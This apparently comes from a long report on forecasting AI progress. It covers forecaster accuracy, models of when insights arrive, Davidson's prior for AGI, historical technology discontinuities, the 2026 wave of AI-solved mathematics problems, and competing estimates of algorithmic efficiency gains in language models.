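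*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now questions every month, which should eventually provide a much longer record. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because it had misinterpreted the answers to one question. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI, but treated their answers as their own probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to call progress rapid may think the probability of rapid progress is much lower than 30%.

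Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored forecasts on its questions along with other forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that a listener would have done well to read their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

The clearest example is the FrontierMath benchmark. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most predictions from the panel, whose members were chosen for expertise. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd joined the panel, AI Digest's self-selected volunteers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so they were more accurate than the panel on this benchmark.

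Forecasters also underestimated AI progress on other measures. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

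Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. He thought a faster trend that began in 2024 might be temporary, so he set his numbers halfway between it and the older trend. He also assumed that low scores would rise by a fixed number of points each period rather than double. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points each period gives 6%, 8% and 10%, while doubling gives 8%, 16% and 32%. The doubling must stop before the score reaches 100%.

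Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell inside the ranges he gave, and the two that fell outside were both much too low. These misses are probably related, and eighteen months of surprises may come from only one or two separate errors. Mathematics and programming benchmarks rise together when models get better at reasoning, so someone who misjudges how fast reasoning will improve will be wrong about many questions at once.

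### Deadlines that passed

Public predictions about products have often been too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in one city. Second Thoughts uses self-driving cars as its example of a technology that advanced rapidly while its expected completion date kept moving back. A car that handles ordinary traffic looks nearly finished, but it must still learn to handle rare situations, many of which engineers discover only by driving.

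AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Radiologists did not become obsolete by 2021. AI did not write 90% of code by the end of 2025, agents did not join the workforce that year in the way OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted, and AI did not become smarter than any human. This success rate may not be typical of AI forecasts, because the site deliberately logs the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

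The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was also too fast, though by much less. It described AI companies automating their own programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared how long reality and the scenario took to reach the same level. If reality takes eight months to reach a level the scenario reached in six, progress is at 75% of the predicted pace. They put the pace at about 65% in February and revised it to about 75% in July.

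At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would finish around the end of 2028, about six months sooner. Neither calculation includes the slower growth in computing and staff that Lifland and Kokotajlo expect. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

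Measured accuracy can depend on how strictly forecasts are marked. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions for the next twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report* and later marks them himself. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that two of the previous ten came true, five came partly true and three failed, which gives an accuracy of 20%, or 70% if the partly true predictions count as correct. The last of the new predictions reads "AGI 2027" and has no definition, so Benaich will have to decide what it meant when he marks it.

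### Correcting for the last error

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI predicted dates that were too early, while many recent forecasts of what AI can do predicted dates that were too late. The recent errors may not justify moving experts' current dates earlier.

Adjusting one forecast by the error in another can go badly wrong, as the mathematics forecast shows. Researchers expected that milestone to take about 30 years, and it seems to have taken 21 months, about a seventeenth as long. In October 2023, researchers in the same series of surveys expected machines to take 24 years to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Dividing that by seventeen gives less than a year and a half, which would have put human-level AI in early 2025, but it did not arrive then. Mathematics suited AI unusually well because a program can check many answers automatically and a model can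 practise on them without waiting for real-world results, which few jobs allow throughout.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a reader who adjusts for the same mistakes may overcorrect. Todd says he had fixed both of his errors by the end of 2025. He now thinks his later forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Errors in AI forecasts have not run in the same direction across different periods and kinds of question, which makes it riskier to correct new forecasts for past errors. In the same year, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology threefold. Researchers in the 1970s had good reason to discount claims about neural networks, because the perceptron had not lived up to its publicity, but many continued to discount them until 2012.

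## Why are algorithmic breakthroughs hard to predict?

Forecasters can correct an outdated starting figure or a growth rate that was too low, but they cannot correct for an idea that nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought such ideas make some forecasts impossible in principle. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacked the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future, as he thought Marx had tried to do.

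*Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. Its premises are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper called the second premise "convincing in itself". If knowledge grows, we will know things tomorrow that we don't know today, and anyone who could state them today would already know them.

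The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with an imagined conversation in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. By describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the forecaster invents the wheel. Similarly, anyone who had predicted in 1985 that neural networks would store information using a running sum and a learned gate would have invented LSTM.

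Popper's argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. A forecaster can know what problem a discovery will solve without knowing the solution. Rosenblatt's 1962 list of unsolved problems, for example, included the one that backpropagation later solved. A forecaster may also know how often discoveries come. An insurance company cannot tell which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate how many will. If insights in AI arrive at a steady enough rate, his argument does not rule out forecasting when enough of them will have arrived.

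### One large insight or a hundred small ones

Suppose that human-level AI needs one more insight, and that insights of the right size arrive at random, on average once every eight years. "At random" means that the chance of one arriving next month is always the same, however long researchers have already waited. The chance that none has arrived after *t* years is then

e^(−*t*/8).

The probability that the insight is still missing falls to 90% after 0.8 years, 50% after 5.5 years and 10% after 18 years. So even a forecaster who knows the exact rate of discovery, and knows that exactly one insight is missing, can only say with 80% confidence that finding it will take between 0.8 and 18 years.

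If several insights have to arrive one after another, the waits add up:

| Insights needed | Average gap | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 0.8 years | 5.5 years | 18 years |
| 3 | 8 years | 9 years | 21 years | 43 years |
| 1 | 24 years | 2.5 years | 17 years | 55 years |
| 100 | 3 months | 21 years | 24 years | 27 years |

The last three rows have the same average total wait, about 24 years, but very different ranges. With a hundred small steps, some come early and others late, and the differences mostly cancel. For *k* insights with an average gap of *g* years, the average total wait is *kg* and its standard deviation is *g*√*k*. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√*k* of the average, which is 100% for one insight, 58% for three and 10% for a hundred.

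This may be why Moravec's forecasts of computer hardware were so accurate. Chips became cheaper through a great many engineering improvements, none of which mattered much to the trend on its own. A new way to train networks that nobody could train before is closer to a single step.

When success depends on a single random insight, a long wait is also no sign that the insight is either near or far off. After ten years without it, the average remaining wait is still eight years.

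The model assumes that insights arrive independently, but real ones come in clusters. One idea makes others possible, and cheaper computers let researchers test many old ideas at once, as happened around 2012. Clustering makes the timing of a hundred insights more like that of a handful of independent ones, so the date is less certain than the last row of the table suggests.

### When the number and the rate are unknown

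Nobody knows how many insights are missing or how fast they come. Suppose a forecaster thinks the number missing is equally likely to be one, three or ten, and the average gap between them is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 16 years. The median wait is then 24 years, close to the 21 years if three insights were known to be missing and the average gap were known to be eight years. But the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is more than three times as wide, running from 2.5 years to nearly 120 instead of from 9 to 43.

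In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, tried to estimate the number from history. It listed the major insights that led to current AI, as far back as China's Han dynasty, and the people who discovered each one. It counted only advances in understanding that let people do more without spending more on computing. Users of its online model then guessed what percentage of the necessary insights researchers had already found, and the model calculated how long the rest would take.

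The user's guess does most of the work. If insights had come at a steady pace from 1956 to 2018, and researchers had found a fraction *f* of them in those 62 years, the rest would take

62 × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* years.

That gives 248 years if *f* is 20%, 62 years if it is 50% and about three years if it is 95%. Nobody can use the list to check *f*, because the list contains only past discoveries. Recent years may also look less productive than they were. A list compiled in 1998 might well have left out LSTM, whose importance was not yet clear.

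Tom Davidson's 2021 model for Open Philanthropy doesn't require an estimate of what fraction of the work is done. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly reports on how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI existed, and he asked what that person should believe. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

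He treated each unit of effort as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The model needs four inputs:

- the date when trials began, usually 1956
- the definition of a trial, such as one calendar year
- the chance of success on the first trial, written 1/*N*
- a number *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate

Davidson calls *v* the number of "virtual successes", because the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen *v* successes in *N* × *v* imaginary trials. After *n* real failures, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is

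1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*).

With *v* = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials, after *n* failures, is *m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%. Davidson's central value for *N*, 300, gives a chance of 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%, as of 2020, after 64 failures.

Most of the inputs matter little. With *N* at 300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 changes the answer from 4.2% to 4.8%, and halving *v* changes it to 3.6%. The first-trial chance matters far more, and it depends on which past cases count as similar to building AGI. Davidson used four groups of cases:

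| Similar cases | His reasoning | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten that could transform society, fewer than half of one should arrive per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
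| Technologies that transformed work and society | There may have been two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | 1/170 | 6.4% |

He considered the arguments from all four groups fairly weak. The eleven successes, for example, leave out fields where researchers tried and failed, so he added a cautious figure. He thought the conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant, because proving a theorem seemed unlike building AGI.

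The central estimate also depends on the definition of a trial. It rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 contain more trials than the same number of earlier years. Davidson combined the different versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036. Other assumptions he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

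He also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, which seems more realistic than a single lucky trial. Their yearly chance of success started much lower, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. Someone who doesn't know how many steps are complete has to allow for the possibility that only one remains.

The model is simple because it uses only those yearly reports, but this is also its greatest weakness. It gives the same answer whether the best AI program can barely play draughts or can prove new theorems. Davidson knew this and offered his figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. The model is most useful against the argument that AGI must be far off because decades of research have not produced it. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. To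 get a chance much less than 5% by 2036, someone using this model must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### How often technologies jump

If a few large insights drive progress, measures of progress should sometimes jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

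The researchers examined 38 trends, from the speed of Atlantic crossings to the heights of buildings. They found a discontinuity of more than ten years in 20 of the trends and one of more than a hundred years in 15 of them. But many of these depended on sparse data or on how one drew the earlier trend. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy explosives released per unit of weight. Penicillin, by contrast, did not cause even a ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis.

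Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they expected jumps. Even among these trends, a trend had such a jump only about once in a thousand years on average. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm a third of them, or 8% of the 50.

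Jumps were common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, where someone with enough money can build a much bigger one. Thirteen of 16 such trends had at least one jump. Jumps were less common in measures closer to what people wanted from a product, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Only two of these six measures had one, and neither jump amounted to a century of progress.

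AlexNet does not count as a jump of even ten years' progress in AI Impacts' data, although it changed the minds of a whole field. The comparison is weak because the ImageNet competition had existed for only two years, so there was hardly any earlier trend to measure against. Still, it suggests that an advance that looks modest on a graph can badly surprise experts. In 2012, they were surprised mostly by which method had produced the improvement.

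Large jumps in technology have been rare even though people have invented many simple things, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. This is a fair reason to start from a low probability of a jump in AI, which some people expect because intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that could be found in a single step and bring an enormous gain. But the rarity of jumps is weaker evidence about timing, because a technology can improve smoothly and still depend on an insight that arrives at an unpredictable date. After such an insight, the trend may become much steeper without jumping. Western Europe's book production, for example, had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the printing press arrived it was doubling every 43.

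### Inventors who thought they were far away

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and in 1942 he ran the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if even the inventors could not tell, other people will get no clear signal that human-level AI is close. He expected AI to have no equivalent of a fire alarm, which lets everyone in a building leave without embarrassment.

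Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that real groups depend on alarms less than the essay assumes. People also respond to evidence that builds up gradually, and to others who speak up about it.

Her answer concerns how people react and doesn't challenge the stories about inventors, which have other problems. Wright was speaking after a season of disappointing glider trials, so his remark may have reflected his mood more than a considered estimate. Fermi's 10% may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Above all, Yudkowsky picked inventors who succeeded sooner than they had expected. By contrast, Rosenblatt thought instant translation of speech was one difficult step away from his perceptron, and it took more than half a century. A fair test would need estimates from many inventors, including those who never succeeded, and nobody has collected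 them.

The examples still support the weaker claim that an inventor's feeling of being near or far is poor evidence of the date. Wright drew that conclusion about himself, saying in 1908 that he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided all predictions.

### A base rate that broke in 2026

Mathematics and theoretical computer science recently provided a much larger test of whether anyone can predict discoveries from their past rate. The most surprising result concerned 3-SAT, a problem with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for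 some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

Researchers could not prove the hypothesis, but they used it to show that many other problems were hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that people could not be completely confident in a stronger version of it, but would probably not disprove it soon. But when Ryan Williams published his odds on the field's open questions in 2019, he thought the stronger version more likely false than true, though he leaned towards believing the basic one.

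In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*).

The factor that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any constant *c*, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and reaches one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. The refutation is therefore very important to theory but has almost no effect on practical computing. It removes one of the main reasons for believing that the problems are hard, but does not show that they are easy.

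The hypothesis had stood for 27 years when OpenAI refuted it. Two researchers posted simpler refutations within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later. Apparently, people could have found the missing idea some time earlier. Nobody could have known that from the length of the wait, because the first 27 years would have passed without a refutation even if the idea had been a century away.

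Fortnow had also misjudged AI. In 2022 he described a "dream task" in which an AI system would take one of his papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them, and he thought the field was a long way from it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes that settling whether P equals NP, the central question of his field, will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

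*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

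Base rates would not have predicted this. Davidson took his figure of 1 in 170 a year from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which proposed the history of conjectures as a guide to open problems in AI. At that rate, a hundred open problems should produce 0.3 solutions in six months, about a hundredth of the actual number. Even if four a year had been the normal rate and not the record, the chance of 32 or more in six months would have been about 2 in 10²⁷. Chance can't plausibly explain a result that unlikely, so the rate must have changed.

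Combining old and new data doesn't make the forecast reliable. There were at most 31 solutions from 1992 to 2025 and then 32 in six months, so at most 63 in about 35 years, or 1.8 a year. That average predicts about one solution in the next six months, right after a period with 32. Using it assumes that 2026 was an unusually good year for the old process, in which human mathematicians worked on a few problems each for years at a time. It doesn't account for a new process in which a company gives thousands of problems to a machine.

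A careful forecaster could have allowed for such a change, but their forecast would not have looked very different. Suppose that at the start of 2026 they had expected 0.9 solutions a year, with a 2% chance of a seventyfold increase. Including that chance would have raised their average expectation from 0.9 to about 2.1, but their median would have stayed at one. The median remains in the low single digits until the chance of the increase approaches 50%. People who report only a median therefore leave out the small chance of a large increase, which was the part of the forecast that mattered most in 2026.

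The steep rise in FrontierMath scores during 2025 was better evidence of the coming change than the list of solved problems. Anyone following the solvers' abilities had reason to expect more solutions, but could not tell how many or which ones.

### Counting attempts instead of years

Davidson's alternative definitions of a trial suggest another fix, which is to count solutions per attempt instead of per year. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. About 63% of the 372 were complete solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. A company that can afford 4,000 attempts at that price will find many solutions in a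 month even if most attempts fail.

This works only if the number of attempts is public, and usually it is not. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, object that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, which gives "a numerator without a denominator". They therefore chose a set of 68 problems in advance, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models $300 to spend on each problem, without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

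The success rate also depends heavily on the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose interesting, difficult ones, while an earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a rate of 45%, more than seven times the rate of complete solutions in October. The rate on any fixed list should fall as the easier problems are solved and rise when a better model arrives. A rate per attempt is therefore more informative than a rate per year, but a forecaster still has to guess how the next model will change it.

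Even with precise rates, mathematicians could not have predicted which ideas would matter. Many described their reactions to the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He was stunned, even though he had used it for years and knew that it worked in unexpected places.

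Insights about AI could speed up in a similar way if AI does more of the search for them. But checking a formal proof takes little compute, while it may take large, expensive training runs to show that a new training method works. Applying the hundredfold jump in mathematics directly to AI research would use a base rate from a different process, the same mistake that made the old rate for conjectures fail.

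## How fast are AI algorithms improving, and can it be measured?

Researchers can try to measure the rate of progress in AI research by how much compute its past ideas have saved. Suppose an old method needs *C* operations to train a model to some level of performance, and a new method reaches the same level with *C*/*f*. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is then *f*. If the old method needs 10²⁴ operations and the new one 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is 4.

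Forecasters use this number to put chips and ideas on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

If a new training method needs a quarter of the old method's compute to produce an equally good model, a company that uses 10²⁴ operations on the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. These calculations assume that an efficiency gain measured in one experiment holds in a much larger one, and much of the disagreement about the speed of algorithmic progress is about whether it does.

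### Reaching AlexNet's level with less compute

AlexNet makes a convenient fixed target, because many later networks matched its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each one needed to do as well as AlexNet on ImageNet. These networks were each the most efficient of their time:

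| Network | Reduction in passes through the images | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet, 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet, so its figure in that column is below 1, but it needed only an eleventh as many passes. The total gain over seven years was a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year. Chips that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved by a factor of 11 in the same time.

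The measured gain depends on some arbitrary details. If AlexNet's designers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, it would have been 99.6% as accurate, and the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the step size more smoothly when training the newer networks, and this alone often multiplied the measured gain by two to four.

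A more serious problem is that the measurement starts with AlexNet. No earlier system had reached its accuracy, so nobody knows how much compute older methods would have needed to match it, and the factor of 44 leaves out the breakthrough that changed the field. Hernandez and Brown think the largest reductions in compute often come before anyone has achieved a capability, so they consider their figure an underestimate.

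They also made an early estimate of effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper because it applied an efficiency gain measured on one image task to everything from translation to Go.

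### A trend drawn through 231 language models

Instead of retraining old models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for 231 of them and fitted a formula. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its prediction error falls as the model and its training text get larger:

error = *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

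Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each weight and each word more effective by a fixed percentage each year, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the data.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, or threefold per year. Later papers sometimes apply the 22,000 figure to 2012 to 2023, which would make the gain only 2.5-fold per year. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so it still contributed more than algorithms did.

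The gain of 22,000 is an extrapolation that nobody has observed. Ho and colleagues point out that no two models in their data differ by even a factor of 10,000, and that the extrapolation ignores the possibility that some improvements only help large models. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. They estimated that the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, produced a gain of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 46. A gain of 7.2 would make the most famous invention in the field equivalent to less than two years of ordinary progress.

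### Taking a modern model apart

If algorithms really became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to name the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and revised many of their figures in 2026. They ran ablation experiments, replacing parts of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million weights) one at a time with older equivalents and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

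The gains were small. Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it gave a gain of a factor of 1.87. Replacing the plain rule for adjusting the weights, used since the 1980s, with a modern one gave 1.67, and a better way of encoding each word's position in the text gave 1.44. Changing the step-size schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also don't multiply. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTM to the Transformer, predicts that the modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the factor was 7.9. They suggest that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in an older one. Combining a company's small improvements, each tested separately, may therefore greatly overstate the total gain.

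Other research supplied estimates for three improvements that the experiments had not tested: the "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text (a factor of 2), better training data (3), and better ways of cutting text into pieces (1.6). Including them brings the total to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, still far below the 22,000 that the trend had implied.

### Gains that grow with compute

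Gundlach and colleagues think the size of the models explains most of the gap. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted the results to

error = 1.9 + *A* ÷ *C*^*α*,

where *C* is the training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of the Transformer's remaining error but only 14% of the LSTM's. To keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs more than twenty times as much, so the Transformer's advantage more than doubles.

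In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gives a factor of 77 for the largest models of 2017, and far more for those of 2023. But a Transformer built from older parts improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one (its exponent was 0.089), so the small inventions that separate the two seem to be worth about the same at any scale.

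Another change that became more valuable with size was a better rule for dividing compute between the model and its training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer with more compute must decide how much to increase each. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of the extra compute on a bigger model. With a hundred times the compute, their rule gives 29 times the weights and 3.5 times the text. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla showed that both should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each. Following the earlier rule wasted little compute on small models, but the waste grew with scale.

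Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains over an LSTM break down as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and all the small improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so every doubling counts equally. On this scale, two changes make up 88% of the total. The total gain from 2012 to 2023, equivalent to about 2.1 times a year, is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data might account for some of the difference.

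This explanation relies on extrapolating the curves five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTMs in the experiments, which used about 10¹⁷ operations. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still passed through the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two changes would still account for most of the total.

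The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Extrapolating from small models is also risky, and Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because his group did this. Commentators in early 2026 often quoted gains of more than 20,000-fold from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and these gains seemed to account for the whole trend. Those figures applied to a larger amount of compute, about 10²³ operations, and the revised paper has replaced them.

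### How the baseline changes the rate

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Such improvements make it impossible to give a single rate of algorithmic progress without saying which older method is the baseline.

A company could train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increase only the compute, by a factor of 4.1 a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the model's gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the company's algorithm had not changed.

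The second figure may not be quite constant either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts also grew with compute. One estimated it at 7 times for 10²² operations and the other at 20 times for 10²⁰. If they are right, even more of the measured progress came from scale, though the two studies imply different amounts.

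In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured it. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the correct division of compute, add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He also excludes better data and methods for handling longer texts, which he considers important but hard to express as efficiency.

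Byrnes also disputes a well-known figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which would be a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, buys many more, and finds that usage drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then bring usage back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as efficient. An outsider who assumed 60% usage for all the new chips has already included this gain, and would count it twice by also treating it as an improvement in algorithms.

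As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that his account is possible. He also says that he has never trained a language model. His argument about scale is still sound, because it depends only on Transformers improving faster with compute than LSTMs do.

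### Why estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year

In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers on the 2024 study, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. Including margins of error, the estimated rates of improvement ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would compound to a gain of 1.6 times and the highest to more than two trillion times. Ho's best guess, which he said might change from day to day, was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

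Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because data is scarce. An estimate needs each model's release date, its ability on a measure that stays useful over time, and its training compute, but companies often keep the compute secret. With data on only a few models, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that were a trend, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5 every month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) every year.

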